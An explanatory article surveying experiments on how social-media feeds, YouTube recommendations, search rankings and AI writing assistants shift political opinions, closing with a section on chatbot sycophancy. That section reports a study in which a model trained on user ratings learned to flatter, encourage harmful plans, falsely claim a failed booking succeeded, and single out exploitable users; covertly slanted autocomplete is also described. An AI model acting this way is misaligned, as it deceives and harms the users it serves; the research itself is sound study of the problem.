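Researchers usually find out what a ranking algorithm promotes by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) compares this group, which included nearly two million active accounts, with users of the ranked feed. Ranking increased the reach of mainstream right-wing politicians more than that of left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied.

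*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other side than a chronological feed did. According to Stray and colleagues' summary of the audit, users felt angry or sad when they saw the political posts the algorithm recommended. They also didn't prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed, so people may respond most to posts they would rather not see.

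Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they collected the first 100 posts that some American users would see in each type of feed, about 270,000 posts per type, and classified the posts with a language model.

| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Share of the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
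| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts, although these users still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The largest change was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. Part of that drop may reflect the comparison with a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post all day, as news organisations often do.

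Audits can't show why an algorithm favours one side. Conservative posts may have attracted more responses, or the company may have made choices that helped them. The difference matters because the optimisation view concerns the first possibility. Huszár and colleagues found a tilt to the right years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

### Facebook's early experiments

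Facebook ran experiments on its users' feeds long before outside researchers could. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million Americans a message that encouraged them to vote and included pictures of friends who said they had voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) checked voting records and found that people who saw this message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The same message without the pictures made no difference.

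In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment on 689,003 people without asking them, leaving some of their friends' emotional posts out of their feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one fewer in every thousand words. The experiment, which caused an outcry over consent, did not measure political opinions.

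### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test whether changing people's feeds affects their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues report.

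Another experiment tested the "echo chamber" idea, that people become more extreme because they hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 adult Facebook users in the United States. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the treatment group saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. The researchers surveyed participants twice before the change and three times during it. A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither change affected political attitudes.

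These null results are informative because the samples were large. With 23,377 people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 0.03 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier answers can make it smaller. Reducing like-minded content for three months therefore probably had an average effect close to zero. But the study could have missed an effect of 0.02 SD, which would be worth knowing about on a platform with so many users.

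The effect of the chronological feed is harder to interpret because the feed changed several things at once. If uncivil posts and posts from untrustworthy sources both make people more hostile, seeing fewer of the first and more of the second could leave hostility unchanged.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. The comparison group, who kept the ordinary algorithm, may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

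The objection matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, since a temporary clean-up of the algorithmic feed would widen that gap. It also means the study compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm, so the experiment might have missed some effect of the usual version on attitudes. But the objection is no reason to think that effect would have been large. Gauthier and colleagues say that unannounced changes to algorithms limit most research on platforms, including their own.

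### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without working with a platform, by using a setting that lets any user of X switch between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov. About three-quarters were already using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

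This produced two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
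|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column, but none in the second, are statistically significant. When the researchers combined the questions on policies and current events, switching the algorithm on made people 0.12 SD more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is about a third of the effect of one openly persuasive chatbot conversation in Kalla's experiment, although the two studies asked about different issues. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

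One explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Someone who sees a conservative activist in the algorithmic feed may start following them, and will still see their posts after switching the algorithm off. People who switched the algorithm on did follow more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This comparison comes from the small minority who let the researchers record their feeds.

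The other explanation is that the two groups were different to begin with. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control what they see might also react differently to an algorithm.

If the first explanation is right, the null result for chronological feeds in 2020 doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had never influenced anyone. Meta's participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment, so any accounts or groups the algorithm had led them to would still have been in their feeds. Experiments in which people leave Facebook avoid this problem. In a 2018 experiment, leaving reduced political polarization. In a 2020 experiment, it appeared to reduce Trump's vote slightly, although the result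 missed the statistical threshold set in advance. But these experiments can't separate the algorithm's effects from those of everything else on the site.

Among X users, almost all the change in opinion appears to have come from Republicans and independents, although the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw by less than it did for Democrats. That share rose from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the effect on opinion differed between the groups, but the pattern fits Mercier's theory of open vigilance, since people are more willing to accept messages that match what they already believe.

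### Hiding or adding hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues changed only how often people saw polarising political posts, rather than replacing the whole algorithm. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as polarising if it had at least four of these features.

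After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved polarising posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so the group saw 91% fewer of them. In the second, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 polarising posts a day from the reader's own political side, an increase of 23%. The control groups kept their usual feeds.

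The researchers measured feelings about the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). According to Northeastern University, the final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2025, also reports shifts of about two degrees in each direction.

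Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change to their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The agreement between the two experiments also makes a fluke less likely. However, both confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. Oddly, adding 23% had as much effect as removing 91%. Adding hostile posts may have a larger effect than removing the same number, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

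The posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys that appeared inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more were about 5 points angrier. When the researchers asked after the experiment how people had felt over the previous week, they found no such difference. They didn't check later whether the two-degree change in feelings about the other party had lasted, so it may also have been short-lived.

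Piccardi and colleagues describe the effect as equal to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. American polarization has grown by less than one degree a year, so even a barely noticeable shift equals several years of growth.

### Five alternative algorithms for six months

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test of the same method, with 9,386 people. They held a competition for algorithms for ranking posts that might reduce hostility, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five algorithms to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a control group kept the ordinary feeds.

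The simplest of the five moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second did the same and also moved down posts with insults or outrage. A third inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

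On average, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so their feelings about the other party changed by less than 1.5 degrees.

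The two most successful algorithms were the one that moved insults down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The added news did not make people measurably better informed, so if it did reduce hostility, it must have done so in some other way. In an earlier experiment by Levy, people who subscribed to news organisations from the other political side became less polarised by a similar amount.

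Such a small effect calls for caution. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). All five algorithms seemed to reduce polarization, but the researchers compared them with the same control group, so if that group happened to become slightly more hostile, all five would look successful. Many people also dropped out. Only 5,700 answered the survey before the election and 3,739 answered the one in January, although those who left didn't differ measurably from those who stayed.

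The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly under the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both algorithms replaced some posts with ones from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, so people may have missed the posts that were removed.

With the new algorithms, people spent on average 0.37 fewer minutes per day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's software had learned to make people hostile because hostility kept them on the site, the new algorithms should have reduced the time they spent there. Piccardi and colleagues also found no measurable loss of engagement when they hid polarising posts. These results are evidence against a strong version of the optimisation view, at least for X in 2024. They don't rule out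 a weaker version, in which the software shows people hostile posts because they attract responses, but other posts would hold people's attention just as well.

### Why the results differ

The main results are easier to compare side by side.

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
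| Facebook, 2020 | Less like-minded content | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| X, 2024 | Fewer or more polarising posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | Not a main outcome |
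| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative algorithms | Up to 6 months | Gap smaller by 1.5 degrees | Not a main outcome |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers changed. Posts from like-minded sources include wedding photographs and football results, so showing fewer of these posts may only slightly reduce the political hostility in a feed. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted hostile posts, which made up about a tenth of what their participants saw. They also excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics, so their results describe people who see a lot of political content. The average Facebook user may have much less hostile content to remove.

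Whether a feed appears to change opinions also depends on which opinions are measured. X's algorithm changed people's opinions about current events but not their feelings about the parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues may be easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. That can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party in seven days. But the polarising posts in their study were about the other party, while a more conservative feed might contain mostly arguments about immigration or Ukraine. People may change their minds mainly about whatever the additional posts discuss.

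Timing could also have reduced the effects in 2020. By October of a presidential election year, Americans have heard a lot about both candidates, which is how Kalla and Broockman explain why canvassing fails at that stage. In the summer of 2023, fewer people may have had fixed views on the investigations into Trump. But the alternative algorithms had a detectable effect during the 2024 campaign, so an election doesn't prevent all change.

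Running an experiment for longer can make the measured effect larger or smaller. People have more time to follow new accounts, as they did on X, but also to get used to a new feed or find elsewhere what it leaves out. Stray and colleagues argue that people adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so an effect measured after that should last as long as the algorithm stays in place. The seven-day experiment can't show whether its effect would have grown or faded.

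Some of the disagreement may not be real. An effect of 0.027 SD is about as large as the margin of error in the 2020 study of like-minded content, so that study could easily have missed it. The confidence interval for hiding polarising posts for a week also includes an effect of half a degree. All the experiments on feelings about the parties are compatible with very small effects above zero. The main exception is the shift in issue opinions on X, which comes from about 1,200 people on one platform and so particularly needs repeating.

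### What experiments on individual users can't detect

In all of these political experiments, researchers changed the feeds of some people and compared them with others whose feeds stayed the same. This method can't detect anything that affects both groups equally.

Suppose politicians have learned from ranked feeds that insults get attention, and their insults have made everyone feel 5 degrees colder towards the other party. Suppose the hostile posts in each person's own feed make that person another 2 degrees colder. If researchers hide those posts from a few thousand people, the treatment group will become 2 degrees warmer than the control group. The other 5 degrees won't appear in the result, because both groups still have the same politicians. If a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, it might eventually reverse all 7 degrees.

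The same applies to newspapers that write their headlines to do well in feeds. Editors won't change how they write if only a few thousand readers have a browser extension. Social media can also affect people who don't use it, for example when the evening news reports an insult that a senator posted that morning, but these experiments don't include them.

Stray and colleagues expect such indirect effects to make a better algorithm more successful if a whole platform adopts it. They cite experiments in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising content, and evidence that people who post adapt to what an algorithm rewards. Their extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons to think the experiments underestimate what a platform could achieve.

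But adaptation could also work against a new algorithm. If posts rose in the feed for sounding compassionate, some politicians would learn to insult their opponents in a compassionate tone. And if an experiment can't detect an effect, that isn't evidence that the effect is large. Showing that feeds have transformed politics would require other evidence, such as a comparison of places where a platform introduced ranking at different times.

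Researchers also depend on what platforms let them do. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) that companies routinely run large experiments but usually don't publish them and rarely collaborate with academics. Browser extensions let researchers run experiments without a platform's permission, but they can't draw on all of its posts, so Piccardi and colleagues had to take the polarising posts they added from other participants' feeds.

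Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds and moderation tools that people use instead of the standard ones. If a whole community adopted an experimental feed, researchers could see whether its members also began to write different posts. The experiment still wouldn't show how national politicians would behave if every large platform made the same change.

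## Whether video recommendations, search rankings and writing suggestions change opinions

Feeds are only one kind of software that selects what people see. YouTube suggests the next video, search engines rank results, and writing assistants suggest how to finish a sentence. YouTube's recommendations have probably caused the most alarm of the three, but the evidence that they change opinions is the weakest.

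### What YouTube recommends

In 2018, Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described YouTube recommending white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. Her claim has three parts, which need different evidence: YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos, people watch them because YouTube recommends them, and watching them makes people's opinions more extreme.

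Researchers who study video recommendations distinguish a "filter bubble", in which viewers keep being offered videos from their own political side, from a "rabbit hole", in which those videos also become more extreme. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to follow trails of recommendations and scored the videos from −1 (very left-wing) to +1 (very right-wing). As the accounts went deeper, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right-wing ones. These accounts were in a filter bubble from the start, but their recommendations became only slightly more extreme.

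Other researchers have been more critical of YouTube. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covered seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommendations in leading people towards it. In one of them, viewers could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks, though this doesn't show how many people do.

### What people watch

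In a study that tracked viewing with a browser plug-in, 9.2% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel, according to the same review. In another 2023 study, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used browser plug-ins with a national sample and found that viewing such content was relatively rare. Viewers tended to score higher on hostile sexism, and most of the viewing came from people who subscribed to the channels. In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other websites, and that those who watched radical videos also liked radical content elsewhere.

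This suggests that many viewers of extreme videos were looking for them. However, browsing records can't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared real people's choices with those of automated accounts, or bots, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

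The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, including 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

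On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

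These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube pulls people towards extremes against their inclinations, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. But a bot that clicks at random is not much like a person, who may pick the most extreme of the 15 videos on offer. The experiment also treats whatever a person watched as their own preference. If YouTube had given someone a taste for far-right videos over the previous three years, the experiment would count that taste as their own, and the recommendations would look moderate by comparison. So the experiment can't test the strongest form of Russell's claim, that software changes what people want.

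### What people believe afterwards

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the third part of Tufekci's claim in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a YouTube-like website with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched an assigned video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants got a "slanted" algorithm, which recommended three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while the rest got a "balanced" algorithm, which recommended two from each. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, but moderates could start with one from either side.

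The slanted algorithm changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced algorithm, it raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video also watched for 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations, a large increase given that the average session lasted 23 minutes.

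Opinions hardly changed. Only two of the 12 comparisons of the algorithms' effects on policy attitudes in the first three experiments were statistically significant, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The samples were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so any missed short-term effect was probably small.

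The fourth experiment tested whether "rabbit holes", sequences of increasingly extreme videos, change opinions. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, much as they would with YouTube's autoplay or Shorts, its short-video service. Sequences that became more extreme had no detectably different effect on opinions from those that didn't. Moderates did respond to which side the videos were on, so the videos could persuade people.

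In the first three experiments, the algorithms changed people's viewing very little. For someone who picks four videos, choosing 12 percentage points fewer from the other side means replacing about half a video, and it would be surprising if that changed anyone's politics. Liu and colleagues accept that months of exposure might have a larger effect, and that they may have missed a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also didn't adapt to each viewer's history, whereas YouTube's can.

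These studies mainly support the explanation that users select what they watch. People mostly watch what they already like, and they may leave if a recommender offers them something else. This limits how many people's opinions YouTube changes, but the videos may still harm the few who seek them out.

### How search rankings influence the undecided

People usually use a search engine because they want to know something, so they may be more open to what it shows them. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson named the possible influence on opinions the "search engine manipulation effect", after showing people search results that put pages favourable to one political candidate at the top. Epstein and Li (2024) report in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that such rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

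Epstein's team usually reports percentage increases, not changes in percentage points. If 50 people in 100 support a candidate before searching and 60 do so afterwards, the team reports a 20% increase.

Epstein and Li repeated the method with 1,137 Americans on three subjects unrelated to elections: artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the subject. Participants read a short summary of each side and gave their opinion, then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but the order differed. A third of participants saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable to one side, another third saw the reverse order, and the control group saw pages favouring each side alternate.

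The number of people who chose the favoured side rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the third subject. In the first experiment, the number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, an increase of about 13 people in every 100. The table shows the average change in opinion on an 11-point scale in the first two experiments, where a plus sign means people became more favourable.

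| Order of the results | Artificial intelligence | Fracking |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable pages first | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Critical pages first | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Alternating (control) | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Critical rankings seem much more powerful than favourable ones partly because reading the pages made people more critical of fracking, even in the control group. Compared with the control group, putting critical pages first moved opinion by 1.0 points and putting favourable pages first moved it by 1.4.

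A common explanation is that people trust the search engine to put the best answers at the top. Epstein and Li suspect that people trust computers too much because they don't understand how computers work. In the experiment in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the bias of a ranking predicted how far opinions changed only when people clicked on an article and read it. This suggests that rankings influence opinions by affecting which arguments people read, although those who clicked may also have been more willing to change their minds.

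Users' own choices limit this influence too. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) gave biased search results to people who already had firm opinions on a debated topic. They tended to read more material that contradicted their views but interacted less with the results, and 19% of users abandoned the search. The researchers suspect a backfire effect, in which an unwelcome message makes people defensive, but some users may just have been bored.

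### From an imitation search engine to an election

Epstein and Li argue that a biased search engine would be unusually dangerous in an election. Campaigns can answer each other's advertisements, but by their figures one company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, and search results leave no record for investigators to examine. Repeated exposure may also strengthen the effect. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, biased results increased the number of people who intended to vote for the favoured candidate by 14.3% after one search and by 22.6% after three.

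An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose one voter in ten is undecided, a third of those look up the candidates, and a biased ranking moves 13 in every 100 of them, as in the experiment on artificial intelligence. The share of all voters who change sides is then

0.1 × 1/3 × 0.13 ≈ 0.4%

which would change the gap between two candidates by almost 0.9 percentage points. That could decide a close election.

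However, the figure of 13 in 100 is probably too high for a real election. The experiments excluded people with strong beliefs, kept everyone on one website and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Real voters have party labels to guide them, and they hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates. The experiments also used unusually lopsided rankings, which ordered every page from one extreme to the other. If a company did this during a national election, journalists might notice even if most voters didn't.

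More independent replications would also help. Epstein and Li cite 15 works that fully or partly replicated the original effect, but they list at least eight of these as their own team's research. The finding that the order of search results can influence people without strong opinions fits what psychologists would expect. But experiments with imitation search engines can't measure how much a real search engine has influenced a real vote.

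### Suggestions that finish the sentence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether writing assistants affect what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When participants paused, a suggested continuation appeared in grey, which they could accept word by word.

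People who had the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The two assistants also shifted people's opinions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

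Laziness explains only part of this. Participants who wrote quickly were influenced most, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions.

Few people noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it.

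Four of the five researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, have since repeated the experiment with newer models and more political subjects. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. This included the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

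In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group didn't change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

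### Why writing changes the writer

Two results suggest that a biased assistant doesn't persuade people only by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. In the first of Williams-Ceci's experiments, another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing alone, and their opinions changed less. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence, whereas one would expect good arguments to persuade people gradually.

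Psychologists have long known that people can persuade themselves by expressing a view. They may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The arguments they have just written may also come to mind more easily than others. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't distinguish between these three explanations. None of them easily explains a change of opinion in people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also changed what those people typed themselves.

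Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, describes how that could happen. Interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions showed that reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work, at the expense of thinking up ideas. Suppose a woman starting an essay on the death penalty would normally think first about her murdered cousin. If the assistant immediately suggests a sentence about wrongful convictions, she might reject it but still spend the next minute thinking about that subject. She can still write whatever she likes, but the software has influenced which considerations she weighs. On the hidden-influence account, this would count as manipulation if she couldn't easily become aware of it.

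In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, people who were told that the writing assistant was biased, either before or after writing, shifted their opinions just as much as people who weren't told. Warnings seem to work better against an openly persuasive chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, that telling people about a chatbot's possible bias made it less persuasive. This is possibly because people can argue with a chatbot in their heads, while people who are busy writing have little attention left for resisting a suggestion.

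The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, and ordinary ones may be much less so. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that essays that stayed neutral on the question were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on a language model. This finding is about people's writing, not their beliefs, but it suggests that writing with AI commonly makes opinions sound milder.

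An AI's slant could also spread without changing the writer's mind. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph about their opinion and also edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the AI's version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. If they published it, readers would get the AI's emphasis under the writer's name.

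### Who is easiest to influence

Overall, the results suggest that people are easiest to influence on subjects they know little about. Liu and colleagues found no effect on attitudes to gun control, which divides Americans by party, and only small effects on the minimum wage, which divides them less. By contrast, *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports that ordering YouTube videos to favour either Scott Morrison or Bill Shorten, rivals to be prime minister of Australia, increased the number of people who preferred that candidate by 51.5%. That would turn a 50–50 split into about 76–24.

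These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of them randomly varied how strongly people felt about the subject, which is hard to do. Participants in the later writing experiments also shifted their views on the death penalty, which many people have held for years, so a weak opinion can't be necessary for a shift.

A slant may not have to go unnoticed to change opinions. When Epstein and Robertson tested more than 2,000 people, the 8.6% who spotted the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. Those people may have read more carefully and absorbed more of the one-sided pages. But together with the failed warnings, this suggests that knowing about a bias does little to protect people who have no other information.

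A committed partisan who watches political videos every night is therefore probably harder to sway than a voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge and looks them up the evening before the election. If the ballot shows no party labels, the first few search results may be all she reads, and she will vote before their effect has time to fade.

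## Whether chatbots trained on human approval learn to manipulate

Researchers gave a slant to the writing assistants that shifted people's opinions. Ordinary chatbots might learn a harmful habit without such instruction if, as Barnes predicted, training on users' ratings teaches them to tell users what they already think. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

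The evidence bears on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a chatbot has learned a tactic, such as praising bad plans, because the tactic earned good ratings. The second is whether the tactic affects what users believe or do. The third is whether the chatbot has an aim, such as keeping a user dependent on it, that it would pursue by other means if the tactic stopped working. These questions are separate because a chatbot could flatter all its users without changing their minds, and could do a lot of damage without having an aim.

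### How ratings can reward pleasing over informing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses during post-training with several "reward signals", which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict human judgements, because it can score far more replies than people could read. Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users provide for free.

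Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into a café. Of 100 people like him, 50 would give a thumbs-up to an honest reply that the rent is more than the café is likely to earn, and 65 would give one to a reply that praises his courage. A chatbot trained on these ratings will learn to praise unless something else in its training counts against it. The man may lose his savings a year later, but his rating won't reflect that because he gave it within a minute of reading the reply.

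*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons why ratings can be misleading. Users may not see everything a chatbot did, so they may reward it for a task it only claims to have finished. Some may deliberately reward harmful replies. Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but a chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. Users often reveal a lot about themselves before rating a reply, so a chatbot could learn to tailor its replies to them.

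### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem, as with a therapist | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
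| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

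At first, all the simulated users rated harmful replies highly. That is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than have someone encourage their addiction. The researchers therefore made only a small share of those users exploitable. Even when the share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it could read about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

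A simple calculation shows why training would favour flattering only the users who respond well to it. Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to honest advice and a thumbs-down to flattery, and the other two do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, a net score of 96. One that flatters everyone scores −96. One that is honest with the 98 and flatters the other two scores 100. In this example, ratings strongly discourage flattering everyone but still reward flattering the two people it will hurt.

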